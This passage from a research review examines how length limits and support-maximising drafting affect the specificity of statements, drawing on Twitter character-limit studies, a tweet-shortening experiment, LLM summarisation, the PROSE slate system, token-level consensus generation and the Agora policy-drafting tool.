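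The 2022 follow-up repeated the comparison on about 141 million English tweets. At lengths near 140 characters, fillers, swear words, adverbs and conjunctions were rarer under the old limit than under the new one, while verbs and negations were equally common. Among pronouns, the old limit affected "I" and "you" most. Tweets that reached the new limit showed similar signs of being squeezed to fit, including a dip in numbers. *Adoption of Twitter's New Length Limit* (2020) had already found this resemblance between 280-character tweets and the old 140-character ones.

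### An experiment with the same messages at different lengths

None of these comparisons shows what a particular writer deleted, because the longer drafts are missing. In *Causal Effects of Brevity on Style and Success in Social Media*, Gligorić, Anderson and West (2019) started with the longer text and paid 99 online workers to shorten 60 tweets of exactly 250 characters. Each tweet had eight shortened versions, ranging from 211–215 characters down to 36–40. A ninth version was only one to five characters shorter than the original, to separate the effect of brevity from that of correcting spelling and punctuation.

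The researchers told workers to keep everything important. Another worker then had to answer three questions about the original tweet using only the shortened version. If the answers were wrong, someone else shortened the tweet again. The researchers waived this test only for the shortest versions, because it was essentially impossible to keep the meaning in 40 characters.

Workers kept verbs and negations most often, and articles, adverbs, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs least often. They kept 64% of words that expressed negative emotion and 54% of those that expressed positive emotion. They kept words for reasoning or doubt, such as "think" and "maybe", no more often than function words. Shortening a complaint may therefore remove its qualifications but leave the writer's anger.

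The table combines these results with those of the follow-up, and adds what a policy proposal could lose along with each kind of word.

| Kind of word | What writers did when space was short | What a proposal could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Fillers and swear words | Used far fewer of them | Usually nothing |
| Adverbs | Dropped many | Emphasis ("really"), or a timetable ("annually") |
| Conjunctions | Dropped many | A link between sentences ("and"), or an exception ("unless") |
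| Hedges and reasoning words | Kept them about as rarely as function words | The writer's doubts or reasons |
| Verbs and negations | Kept most of them | The action, or whether the proposal requires or forbids it |
| Numbers | Used fewer in tweets that reached 280 characters | The amount |
| Names | Sometimes abbreviated them, as with "dems" and "reps" | Little, if readers know the short form |

The row for names is based on one example from the experiment, because none of the studies counted names separately. The rows for adverbs and conjunctions matter most here. "Unless" and "and" are both conjunctions, so a finding that writers dropped conjunctions can't show whether they removed padding or an exception.

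Some edits removed content. Workers often replaced a long, specific phrase with a short, general one. One of them changed "opinions expressed in books and movies" to "they say in books and movies", which drops the reference to opinions. In another tweet, somebody recovering from addiction wrote that it isn't always easy and that watching *Buffy* helps when they feel weak. A version cut to between 30% and 40% of the original length left out the difficulty, even though one of the three test questions was about it. The researchers acknowledge the omission and suggest that workers may sometimes have guessed the answers.

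### Whether readers preferred the shorter text

In the second half of the experiment, 623 other workers compared each version with the original and chose the one they thought would get more retweets, casting 27,000 votes in total. Versions that were corrected but barely shortened beat 65% of the originals. Versions with 10% to 20% of the characters removed did best, and those cut by up to 30% or 40% still did better than the ones that were only corrected. When the researchers asked a separate group to make tweets more popular without mentioning length, that group usually shortened them too, by a median of 16%.

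Evidence from Twitter is much weaker. In the pairs matched by user, 21.6% of squeezed tweets got at least one retweet, against 20.4% of unsqueezed ones. The difference reversed in the pairs matched by hashtag, and the share of tweets with at least one like barely differed in either comparison. An earlier study, which Gligorić and colleagues cite, paired tweets by the same user with the same link and found that the longer one did better on average.

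The votes don't show that readers prefer precise text. In a pilot, workers who chose the short version mostly praised it as concise, direct and clear, while those who chose the original often valued its information and completeness. One participant in the main experiment liked short tweets because they have "a more open ended feel". The *Buffy* version that omitted the difficulty of addiction beat the original with 54% of the votes.

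Some of the successful deletions would be risky in a policy, because "any" and "few" can determine how much a proposal covers, and a writer seeking retweets has no reason to keep them. Removing "few" was associated with a better-than-typical result in all 11 cases, and removing "any" in 24 of 36. These counts are small, and the researchers didn't assign the edits at random.

### Political replies with more space

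If writers omit reasons when space is short, they should include more of them when the limit rises. In *Brevity is the Soul of Twitter*, Jaidka, Zhou and Lelkes (2019) used software to classify the language of 358,242 replies to American politicians from January 2017 to March 2018. After Twitter raised its limit to 280 characters, replies were less uncivil, more polite and more constructive, but showed less empathy and respect for other people's views.

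Good Authority's *Twitter got somewhat more civil when tweets doubled in length* defines uncivil replies as those containing abuse, racist slurs or threats. Replies with justification gave information or personal views, usually with a link to a source, and constructive replies often checked facts, resolved conflicts or proposed solutions. After the limit doubled, justification increased, as did constructive replies aimed at checking facts. The changes were small, with daily shifts of a little over 1% in the average quality of discussion. Incivility had little room to fall because only 4% of the political messages in the study were uncivil, according to Philadelphia Magazine's *Penn Study Finds People Who Send Longer Tweets Are Less Mean*.

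Jaidka and colleagues think the extra characters encouraged people to reflect and write more complete responses. A simpler explanation is that links, reasons and polite phrases take up space, and people who already wanted to include them now had room. Either way, the result suggests that the old limit had kept some reasons out, as a 140-character cap would have done in Seattle's Polis conversation.

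The study doesn't show that longer replies contained more concrete proposals. Its category for constructive replies includes both proposed solutions and corrected facts, and a link can support a very vague opinion. A comparison over time also can't fully separate the effects of the new limit from those of other events in American politics in those months. Lelkes himself warned, in the Annenberg School for Communication's *Brevity is the Soul of Twitter*, against attributing differences between platforms to their character limits, because the platforms differ in many other ways.

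### Padding, content and concreteness

Light shortening mostly removed padding, but deeper shortening also removed content. Neither the Twitter studies nor the experiment gives good evidence that a cap made text more concrete. The example below shows how the same cuts could affect a proposal about school streets. The versions and their specificity scores, on the scale from 0 to 3, are illustrative.

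| Version | Characters | Specificity | What the cut removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I really think the city should set a 30 km/h limit on every street with a school, unless it is a bus route." | 107 | 2 | Nothing yet |
| "Set a 30 km/h limit on every street with a school, unless it is a bus route." | 76 | 2 | The filler, the hedge and the actor |
| "Set a 30 km/h limit on every street with a school." | 50 | 2 | The exception |
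| "Slow the traffic near schools." | 30 | 1 | The amount and the exact streets |

The first cut makes the sentence more direct but drops "the city", so readers who don't know who sets speed limits might wonder whether the proposal is for the city or the national government. The second cut makes the proposal stricter by extending it to bus routes. Only the last cut makes the proposal vaguer, and a cap of 60 characters wouldn't have required it. So a tighter cap may remove a proposal's qualifications before it reduces the proposal to a platitude.

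What writers cut first to fit a length limit depends on their aim, so on this point the Twitter evidence transfers badly to AI-drafted consensus statements. People who tweet usually want attention, which anger and flat refusals can attract. A model that drafts for agreement may instead cut the negative emotion that human writers protected, and perhaps also the negations they tended to keep, since "no cars outside schools" will annoy more drivers than "safer streets outside schools".

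None of these studies measured commitment to a policy. Gligorić and colleagues published the original and shortened tweets from their experiment, so a coder could score them for specificity, but many are personal stories, like the one about *Buffy*, and propose nothing. Researchers would learn more by repeating the experiment with policy proposals, asking one group to shorten them for clarity and another for the widest agreement.

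### What language models drop

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly tested 13 models by having them summarise the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The documents were medical trial abstracts, sections of papers on language technology and astrophysics, and meeting transcripts. For each kind of document, the researchers compiled questions that a summary might answer, such as which condition a trial treated. They split the full answers into separate claims and used software to check which claims each summary supported.

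In the medical summaries, the models included the study's focus and the condition even at 10 words, but the study's design and the statistical significance of its results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. The shorter summaries therefore left out much of what a reader needs to judge how far to trust the result. A model might similarly reduce a detailed proposal to its topic, though a summary of a medical trial is very different from a statement that people will vote on.

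The summaries didn't always drop less common information. Only about a quarter of the abstracts mentioned adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts included them fairly consistently. Models can evidently keep a qualification when they treat it as important.

Switching to another model may not change much about what gets included. Models from the same company didn't consistently make choices more similar to each other's than to those of competitors' models, and the choices of newer and larger models tended to be closer to those of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Asking a model what is important doesn't help much, because its answers didn't match what it kept. The models' choices were only weakly related to the ratings of 18 human experts.

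The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may choose differently. But the method would suit consensus statements well. Researchers could replace the questions about trial design with questions about who has to act, how much they have to do and which cases are exempt, and record the length at which each answer disappears.

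## PROSE: word budgets, minimum lengths and a penalty for generic wording

PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine) is a research system that uses a language model to write a slate, a set of statements that together represent a population's views. Each group of like-minded people gets a number of words in proportion to its size. The designers noticed that the model favoured generic wording and added three rules to counteract this. They also published every slate from their experiments, so anyone can check how concrete the statements are.

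### From a fixed number of statements to a word budget

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach behind PROSE. Social choice theory studies how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision, usually by choosing from a fixed list, such as the candidates in an election. Fish and colleagues replaced the list with every statement that somebody could write on a topic. Nobody can vote on all of those, so a language model writes promising statements and predicts how each participant would rate them. To get five statements from 100 people, the process looks for a statement that 20 of them would rate as highly as possible. It adds this statement to the slate, assigns it to those 20 people and repeats the search with the rest. If the model's answers were perfect, the slate would never neglect a group of 20 people who agree, meaning that no 20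 people would all rate another statement at or above some level while each rated their assigned statement below it.

Fish and colleagues tested the process on abortion policy. One sample of 100 US residents wrote down their views, and a second sample of 100 rated the five resulting statements. The researchers then assigned 20 of these raters to each statement, and 84 of the 100 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was 78 for a slate that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt, so most of the success didn't depend on the more elaborate process.

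Fish and colleagues required each statement to express a whole viewpoint on abortion, whereas Polis allows one idea per statement. They argue that if each statement had covered a single aspect, with each person's claim to representation spread over several statements, the result would have been "vague, inoffensive statements". In early tests, the model sometimes took no position and merely called abortion a sensitive and controversial topic, so they added a filter for such statements. The filter caught none in the main trial.

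Their process fixes the number of statements but not how long each one is. In *Generative Social Choice*, a follow-up with the same main title, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) instead set a word budget for the whole slate and let the software decide how many statements to divide it into. Their conference slides summarise the aim as x% of users controlling about x% of the words. If nine people out of ten hold one opinion, two statements of equal length would be misleading, so the majority's opinion gets nine-tenths of the words.

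### How PROSE writes and selects statements

PROSE needs a total budget of *B* words and some text from each of *n* people. One rule links length to support:

**A statement of c words needs at least c × n / B supporters, rounded up.**

Three of the four experiments had 80 people and a budget of 160 words, or two words per person. A 10-word statement therefore needed 5 supporters and a 40-word statement needed 20. The fourth experiment had 41 people and a budget of 164 words, or four words per person.

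PROSE builds the slate in rounds:

1. It sets a word limit and a required level of approval, starting with long statements and very high approval.
2. It looks for people with similar views, usually in groups just large enough to afford a statement of that length.
3. It gives GPT-4o what the group's members wrote and prompts it to draft a statement within the limit. This is the generative query.
4. It has GPT-4o predict how every remaining person would rate each draft, on a scale that runs up to 6. This is the discriminative query.
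5. If the most popular draft has enough supporters for its actual length, PROSE adds it to the slate. It assigns the required number of supporters to the draft, starting with the most enthusiastic, and leaves them out of later rounds.
6. If no draft has enough supporters, PROSE tries a shorter limit. Once it has tried the shortest, it lowers the required level of approval.

The second step uses separate clustering software because GPT-4o did poorly at identifying people who agreed with one another. PROSE also creates several drafts in each round and reconsiders earlier ones, which makes it less dependent on any single answer from the model.

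The guarantee resembles that of Fish and colleagues, but it weakens gradually as the model makes mistakes. One mistake is that GPT-4o often wrote well below its word limit, which Boehmer and colleagues interpret as searching only among shorter statements. If the search covers only statements up to half the permitted length, the guarantee covers only groups at least twice as large as the rule requires. Small groups can therefore lose their representation when a model writes too briefly. The theorem also assumes a slower version of the process that tries every possible length, whereas PROSE tries at most 17.

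### What a small group can afford to say

The rule treats popular opinions fairly, but it makes no allowance for complicated ones. Here is what three versions of the school-street proposal would need with 80 people and 160 words:

| Statement | Words | Supporters needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Slow the traffic near schools." | 5 | 3 |
| "Set a 30 km/h limit on every street with a school." | 11 | 6 |
| "Set a 30 km/h limit on every street with a school during school hours, except for emergency vehicles." | 18 | 9 |

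Five people who agree on the full proposal have only enough words for the first version. A skilful drafter could help them by writing "Limit every school street to 30 km/h", which has seven words and needs four supporters. With their ten words, they could then add "during school hours" or "except emergency vehicles", but not both. The group could join others who want something similar and share a longer statement, but it would keep its exceptions only if the others accepted them.

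Polis limits every statement to 140 characters, however many people support it. PROSE ties length to support, so the smallest groups get the least room, even though readers often know least about their views. At two words per person, someone with an unusual experience can't describe it. Two of the drug-review slates end with "Disappointing." and "Disappointed hope.", each representing one person. A larger budget would help, but 10 words for each of the 80 people would make the slate 800 words long, and the budget is meant to keep it short enough to read.

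### The penalty, the minimum length and the request for detail

Boehmer and colleagues observed that language models tend to rate short, generic statements more favourably, though they don't report how strong the tendency was. The likely reason is that generic statements contain little to disagree with. This bias directly affects the outcome in PROSE because the model's predicted ratings replace votes.

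Their main remedy was to split the predicted rating into two scores, each from 1 to 6. Agreement measures how much of the statement the person would accept. Specificity measures how many of the details in the person's own text appear in the statement. PROSE combines them as follows:

**Score = agreement − k × (6 − specificity) / 5**

The number *k* sets the strength of the penalty, and all the experiments used 1. The table shows three invented cases.

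| Statement | Agreement | Specificity | Score if k = 0 | Score if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 6 | 1 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Detailed, nearly all of it acceptable | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Detailed, with a contested part | 4 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

Without a penalty, the generic statement scores higher than both of the others. It falls below the first detailed statement once *k* exceeds 0.625. With *k* at 1, the third statement still loses to the generic one by more than a point, although an agreement score of 4 means that the person accepts about 70 to 80% of it. It would beat the generic one only with a *k* above 2.5. The penalty therefore favours detail in close cases but can't make up for a detail that people dislike, which is the kind that votes tend to remove.

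The penalty also keeps the most generic statements from qualifying in the first rounds. PROSE starts with a required score of 5.5, and a statement with a specificity of 1 can't score above 5.0. Such a statement can qualify once the requirement drops to 5.

PROSE's specificity score measures how much of one person's text a statement preserves, whereas the 0 to 3 scale measures commitment. If a resident wrote only that traffic is terrible and somebody should do something, "The city must do something about its terrible traffic" could get full marks for specificity without committing anyone to anything. This is reasonable for a system meant to represent opinions, because adding a speed limit that nobody mentioned would misrepresent people. But it means the penalty can only preserve detail that participants have supplied.

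The second remedy was a minimum length, set at 10 words in the drug experiments and 8 in the other. PROSE waived it in the last round. In the Bowling Green slate, 11 of the 19 statements have fewer than 8 words, so the minimum seems to apply to the word limit given to the model rather than to the finished text. Enforcing it on the finished text wouldn't have ensured concreteness. It would have admitted "This birth control is misery in a pill, avoid it", which has exactly 10 words, and excluded the seven-word statement about a speed limit for school streets.

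The third remedy was an instruction in the drafting prompt that the level of detail "should be VERY HIGH". The prompt also specifies a "short, strong opinion" with a single clear stance. These instructions conflict when the limit is 10 words, and a program can check only the word limit.

### Results on four datasets

Boehmer and colleagues tested PROSE on two sets of reviews of a birth-control pill, one set of reviews of the weight-loss drug Contrave, and comments by 41 participants in the Polis conversation about Bowling Green. The most informative comparison for length is with a version that produced five statements without any word limit. The table shows the average rating, from 1 to 6, that people were predicted to give their assigned statement.

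| Dataset | PROSE | Five statements, no word limit | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 3.42 | 3.05 | 0.011 |
| Birth control, extreme and middle ratings only | 3.87 | 3.11 | below 0.001 |
| Weight-loss drug | 3.39 | 3.20 | 0.224 |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 2.76 | below 0.001 |

PROSE had the higher average each time, although the difference for the weight-loss drug isn't statistically significant. The unlimited slates were two to three times as long as PROSE's. The gap in ratings was wider among the people each slate represented worst. A quarter of people had a rating of about 2 or lower with the five long statements, compared with about 3 or lower with PROSE.

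The two versions differ in more than length, so comparing them does not by itself show that word limits improve statements. In the first birth-control experiment, PROSE produced 14 statements, and all but the last needed between five and eight supporters. Each of the five long statements had to suit 16 people. Boehmer and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the number of statements, since five were too few to cover the full range of opinions. Fish and colleagues expected smaller groups to yield more specific statements. PROSE also used about five times as much computation, so it had many more drafts to choose from. A fairer test of length would give both versions 14 statements and limit the words in only one.

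GPT-4o gave the ratings because asking the original reviewers and residents wasn't feasible. The researchers used a different prompt from the one inside PROSE, so that PROSE wouldn't be optimising for the same score used to evaluate it. This prompt tells GPT-4o to list what the statement leaves out of the person's opinion and reasoning, and to give the top rating only to statements that capture every detail. A 3 means the statement captures a majority of the details with some omissions, and a 4 means it captures about two-thirds of them. The evaluation therefore rewards the same quality that PROSE's penalty encourages, which gives PROSE an advantage over methods without the penalty. But the version with five statements seems to have had the same penalty, and its greater length gave it more room for detail, which makes PROSE's result against it more impressive.

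The researchers checked both prompts against real votes from 51 Bowling Green participants. For 84% of the participants, GPT-4o gave higher average ratings to comments they had voted for than to comments they had voted against. The ratings can therefore usually distinguish what people support from what they oppose. But nobody voted on a generic and a detailed version of the same idea, so the check doesn't show that people give detail as much weight as the evaluation does.

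The experiments can't show which of the three remedies helped, or whether any did. Boehmer and colleagues report no run without the penalty, without the minimum length or without the request for detail. They also don't report varying *k*, which they describe as a setting that lets users choose how much detail they want. That seems plausible but remains untested. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might need a different value of *k* or show less of the bias.

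### How concrete the slates were

The published slates allow a more direct check, and the most useful comparison in Bowling Green is with a simpler clustering method. It sorted people into clusters, gave each cluster its share of the word budget and used the same drafting prompt as PROSE. It didn't use predicted ratings to choose between drafts, so it had no penalty for generic wording. The PROSE slate has 19 statements in about 152 words, while the clustering slate has 8 in about 155. The specificity scores below use the 0 to 3 scale and are illustrative.

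| Method | Statement or excerpt | Specificity | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | "Bowling Green desperately needs better traffic solutions." | 0 | Nobody could object, and any measure would fit. |
| PROSE | "Bowling Green needs fair access to education." | 0 | Each reader can supply their own idea of fairness. |
| PROSE | "Fund arts education now." | 1 | It gives a direction but no amount. |
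| PROSE | "BG needs traffic cameras to improve safety now." | 1 | It names a measure but no number or place. |
| PROSE | "Warren County deserves countywide high-speed internet as a basic public utility!" | 2 | It defines the area and makes internet access a public utility. |
| Clustering | "Refugees are welcome!" | 0 | It expresses an attitude and proposes nothing. |
| Clustering | "adding turn lanes, blocking left turns on busy roads" | 1 | It names measures but leaves the roads open. |
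| Clustering | "Fairview Ave desperately needs a traffic circle at Kereiakes Park" | 2 | It names the measure and the place. |

Six of PROSE's 19 statements are about traffic. They total 54 words, and only the one about cameras names a new measure. The clustering slate uses 22 words to propose a particular junction design at a particular place and explain why. Yet PROSE, with its vaguer traffic proposals, represented people far better by the researchers' metric, with an average rating of 3.54 compared with 2.79 for clustering. Clustering's lower rating isn't surprising, because a statement about one junction doesn't address the other problems that people in the same cluster raised.

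Boehmer and colleagues say PROSE produces so many short, overlapping statements because a long draft often just misses the required level of approval in an early round. PROSE then tries a shorter limit, finds a few people who would rate a short statement very highly, adds it to the slate and removes those people. By the time the required level has dropped far enough for the long draft, PROSE has already removed some of the draft's supporters. The limits started at 80 words, but no statement in the four PROSE slates has more than about 30. The researchers think the short statements succeed partly because many participants made only a few points, which a short text can cover.

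This works against the penalty, which favours statements that preserve people's details. The order of the rounds can divide supporters of a detailed statement before it qualifies. Raising *k* might not fix this, because lower scores for everything generic could also delay the long drafts, where each of the many supporters sees only some of their own details.

Removing the word limit created a different problem, because a long statement can include many details by combining many people's requests. One of the five long Bowling Green statements asks for turn lanes, a ban on left turns and traffic cameras, and also covers electricity and internet rates, an ice rink and a bypass. Most of these proposals are more concrete than PROSE's, but few residents would want exactly this combination, and a voter would have to accept or reject all of it together.

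In the drug reviews, the word limit removed information that a patient might need. One of the unlimited birth-control statements advises readers to take the pill at the same time every day, preferably at night. Others mention seizures, vision loss and blood clots. None of this appears in PROSE's two birth-control slates, which warn in general terms of severe or unpredictable side effects. Some of their statements are nearly duplicates. For example, one says that the pill works well after initial side effects "settle down", and another says the same once they "subside". The clustering slate includes the statement "Deadly drug.", probably for a single reviewer. Few people can report a rare and serious harm, and two words are too few to explain what happened.

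A word limit can be unreliable when it exists only in a prompt. For another baseline, Boehmer and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the Bowling Green comments and told it not to exceed 164 words under any circumstances, but the model wrote about 200. Some of its proposals were quite concrete, including a ban on chaining pets, but the extra words make the comparison with PROSE less fair.

### Consensus statements built one token at a time

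Most systems have a model write a complete statement and then test whether people would accept it. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, tested a method that intervenes while the model is writing. For each participant, they prompt a language model with that person's opinion and calculate how likely it would be to write each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software then searches for a sequence of tokens that scores well even for the participant it suits least.

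How far ahead the software searches affects how definite its wording can be. If it considers only the next token, it may choose what Blair and Larson call "less informative tokens that avoid commitment". Suppose some residents want to close a road to cars and others don't. After "The city should", the word "consider" will offend nobody, while "close" will score badly with the opponents. Software that looks several tokens ahead might find "close the road on Sundays", which the opponents could accept, before it rejects "close". Blair and Larson give this as a reason for looking ahead, but they don't measure whether doing so makes statements more specific.

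Their prompts also specify statements of fewer than 50 tokens, about 35 to 40 English words, but nothing enforces the limit and many statements exceed it. When Blair and Larson ran their method on the same 41 Bowling Green participants as PROSE, beam search, which keeps several promising versions at each step, produced a 78-word statement. It calls for action on housing, public transport and mental health, better roads, and an inclusive community, but doesn't mention the internet or schools, the subjects of 9 of PROSE's 19 statements.

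This statement scored best of three on the researchers' own measure, perplexity, which captures how hard a text is for a model to predict when prompted with one participant's opinion. Each statement gets the figure for the participant with the worst result, and lower is better. The beam-search statement scored 3.29. A 102-word statement from an imitation of the Habermas Machine scored 14.08, although it was the only one of the three to mention traffic cameras, parking enforcement and tenants' rights. Stock phrases probably score better because a street name or a specific policy is harder to predict than a call for better infrastructure. The result comes from a single run with a small model, so it only hints that a score can penalise concrete detail even when no voter has objected to it.

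Beam search did worse in a different kind of evaluation. On five other questions, Blair and Larson had GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, rank six methods' statements from each participant's point of view, and recorded the worst rank each method received. Beam search's worst rank averaged 5.07 out of 6. A simpler method, writing 50 statements and keeping the one with the best perplexity, did much better, at 3.33.

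The same 50-token request also produced very different statements on whether we are living in a golden age of democracy. Beam search produced a 42-word statement that we are not, although two of the five participants had written that we are. The method that looks a few tokens ahead produced about 150 words, concluding that the state of democracy is "complex and multifaceted" without taking a position.

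## Agora: drafting policies for the highest predicted support

PROSE uses predicted ratings to choose between a language model's drafts. Agora, a training tool from MIT, instead shows people the predicted support for their draft as they write, so they can see how each change in wording affects that support. Ravi and colleagues tested Agora in 2026 with students who had no template and could earn a bonus for high support. The experiment therefore gives some idea of how people write when high support is their only goal.

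### One group with reasons and one without

An AI interviewed 90 American workers about their lives, the minimum wage, and whether companies should hire domestic applicants ahead of foreign ones. When a user submits a policy, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reads each transcript and predicts how much that person would agree with it, from 0 to 100. It also explains each prediction and suggests what might make the person more likely to agree. The screen shows the interviewees as avatars along a line from opposition to support.

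The 44 university students revised a policy on the minimum wage and then one on hiring, trying to raise the average predicted support. Those in one group could click on an avatar to hear clips from that person's interview and read a summary of their reasons. The others saw only how support was distributed.

If drafters need to know why people object in order to find the right exemption, we would expect students who could hear people's reasons to have written more specific policies than students who couldn't.

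### How the study scored quality

Ravi and colleagues scored every draft separately from its predicted support, with this formula:

**Quality = validity × (specificity / 3 + justification / 2 + acknowledgement) / 3**

Validity is 1 for a real policy statement and 0 for nonsense, and a nonsense statement gets a total of 0. Specificity uses the 0 to 3 scale adapted from VanSickle-Ward. Justification is 0 for no reason, 1 for a vague benefit and 2 for a reason clearly linked to the proposal. Acknowledgement is 1 if the statement mentions or accommodates a competing concern. Specificity, justification and acknowledgement count equally because the researchers found no strong theoretical basis for prioritizing one.

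The four statements below are invented and the scores are illustrative. All four are valid and none gives a reason.

| Statement | Characters | Specificity | Acknowledgement | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Raise the minimum wage." | 23 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| "Raise the minimum wage to $20." | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0.22 |
| "Raise the minimum wage to a level that is fair to workers and realistic for employers, taking proper account of the economic conditions in each community." | 154 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 |
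| "Raise the minimum wage to $20 over four years, let firms with fewer than 20 staff pay $17, and cover their extra costs with a tax on incomes above $1 million." | 158 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |

The third statement scores twice as high as the second, although it gives no amount. Acknowledging another view adds as much to the total as going from a pure aspiration to a fully worked-out policy. That makes sense in a tool for teaching students to consider other people, but the total can't be used to measure concreteness.

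Claude Opus 4.6 did the scoring. To check its scores, two human coders independently scored 12 pilot statements, discussed their disagreements and revised the instructions, and then repeated the process. Claude scored the same 12 statements three times. Cohen's kappa between the human scores and Claude's median scores was 0.90 for specificity, 0.89 for justification and 0.83 for acknowledgement. These figures probably overstate how well Claude would agree with human coders on other statements, since the coders had tailored the instructions to those 12.

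### Support rose equally in both groups

Average predicted support started near 50% and reached about 70 to 75% in both groups, so students who never heard a reason did as well as those who could. The quality scores differed more:

| Measure | Could hear reasons | Saw only support | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity (0–3) | 1.68 | 1.57 | 0.635 |
| Justification (0–2) | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.618 |
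| Acknowledgement (0–1) | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| Total quality (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.053 |

Acknowledgement was the only component that differed clearly, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. It accounts for nearly four-fifths of the gap in total quality. Specificity differed by about a tenth of a point, which could easily be chance.

These results therefore only partly support the argument about exemptions. Students who could hear reasons did take more account of other people's concerns, and some did so concretely. One proposed a general minimum wage with a higher minimum for first responders. Another would have let companies hire overseas workers only if they were demonstrably more skilled. But a statement can also acknowledge small businesses by promising to "support" them, which doesn't make it more specific.

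Adding concrete accommodations didn't reliably raise predicted support either. One student added an explicit subsidy for small businesses and complained that the model didn't seem to take it into account. The model may have failed to register the subsidy or predicted that it would change nobody's mind, but either way the student had little reason to keep it.

Of the students who saw only support, one described feeling like a data analyst trying to maximise numbers. Another began with extreme versions of a policy and looked for the best compromise between them. Ravi and colleagues say this group mostly compromised by lowering a figure or softening the language. Lowering a figure from $20 to $17 leaves a statement just as specific, which may help explain why the two groups' specificity scores were so close.

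Each student's specificity score also averages all the drafts on a topic, so a policy that began at 3 and ended at 1 would look the same as one that stayed at 2. To find out whether students gave up detail to gain support, researchers would have to compare the changes in specificity and predicted support from one draft to the next.

### Hiding the meaning with more words or fewer

Ravi and colleagues interviewed 12 of the students. One student who saw only support levels wanted a neutral statement and kept adding words that "kind of mask the meaning of the statement itself". Another in the same group described trying to "convolute the statement" instead of considering other points of view. But a student who could also hear people's reasons said that "the less you say, it seems better".

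Both strategies can make a statement vaguer. In the table of invented statements, a writer who starts with a $20 minimum wage can delete the amount, which leaves 23 characters, or replace it with 127 characters about fairness and local conditions. Either edit lowers specificity from 2 to 1.

A length cap blocks only the second strategy. Polis's 140-character limit would exclude the long vague statement and admit the short one. It would also exclude the most specific statement in the table, which is only four characters longer than the long vague one. A writer could trim either long statement to fit, but the vague one would still be vague if cut to "Raise the minimum wage to a fair and realistic level". A length floor blocks deletion but encourages padding.

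An organiser who expects padding still has a reason to set a cap, provided there is a separate check for content. Readers can see at once that "Raise the minimum wage" gives no amount, but the longer version sounds considered and may make them think somebody has worked out the details.

The interviews show that some students used these strategies, but not how common either was or whether the extra words caused the rise in support. Padding may have worked because it added reassuring phrases about employers and communities, or made a disliked figure less prominent.

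The extra words themselves might also have raised the model's predictions of support. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five language models as judges of written answers, partly by having them choose between an answer and a padded version of it. Three of the models tended to choose the padded version, while a Claude model chose the original slightly more often. Judging an answer differs from predicting a worker's opinion, so this is only a possible explanation. Such a bias would add to the preference for generic statements that Boehmer and colleagues observed.

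Ravi and colleagues acknowledge that predicted support doesn't inherently reward specific or well-justified policies and may work against them. They suggest that future versions also show feedback on quality. If that feedback is the total from their formula, a student could raise the total by adding a vague phrase about balancing everyone's needs. Showing specificity as a separate score would avoid this.

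### Why the wage policies were more specific

The topic affected how specific the students' policies were much more than access to reasons did. On a specificity scale from 0 to 100, students who could hear reasons averaged 67.9 for their minimum-wage policies and 44.0 for their hiring policies. Students who saw only support averaged 61.9 and 41.7. Converted to the 0 to 3 scale, the gap between topics is 0.6 to 0.7 points, about six times the gap between the groups.

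Ravi and colleagues think familiarity may explain part of this. Americans hear a lot about the minimum wage, whereas several students said they knew little about the arguments over foreign hiring and had to learn them while drafting. Everyone also worked on the minimum wage first, so fatigue may have made the hiring policies worse.

Another possible explanation, which is an inference and not a finding of the study, is that the wage question works like a template. A minimum wage is an amount of money, so the question prompts students to give a figure even though the tool doesn't require one. Writing "$15" is enough for a 2 on the specificity scale. The hiring question has no obvious unit, so to reach a 2, a student had to come up with a condition, such as preferring domestic applicants when candidates are equally qualified.

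An amount also seems harder to fake than an actor or a condition, because "a fair amount" is plainly not a number and a program can check for digits. The number might still be bad or apply to the wrong people, but voters would at least have something specific to reject.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) offers some indirect support for this explanation. Its AI personas quickly agreed when they wrote open-ended policies, such as three to ten brief rules for groups of AI agents, but their answers varied more when they were asked to divide a fixed budget in percentages. Choosing percentages probably exposed differences that general wording had let them avoid, though the two tasks differed in more than the form of the answer.

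Researchers could separate the explanations by changing the questions. One group of students might write about what share of vacancies companies should reserve for domestic applicants, and another about how far companies should favour them. Some students could propose a figure for the minimum wage, while others proposed a way to protect low-paid workers. If the form of the question matters, the versions that call for a figure should produce more specific policies on both subjects. Varying the order of the questions would show how much fatigue contributed.

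### Whether real voters would agree

No real voter endorsed the students' policies, so the rise to 70 or 75% shows only that the students learned to write policies for which GPT-4.1 predicts more support. Ravi and colleagues give the accuracy of its predictions as 85% on the project's web page but 82% in their paper. Judging either figure requires knowing how accurate a much cruder method would be.

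In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict that person's answers in 19 new studies. The model was about 75% accurate, but random answers scored 63%, and the same model scored 73% with no information about the person. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's real answers and the predictions averaged only 0.20. Agora's model has an easier task, because the interviews covered both policy topics directly. But it still has to predict how people would react to small wording changes they never discussed.

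Prediction errors matter more when students revise their policies to raise the predicted support. A student who tries 20 versions and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to select wording that the model overrates. The model could therefore be fairly accurate on ordinary statements and still overestimate support for the ones students keep.

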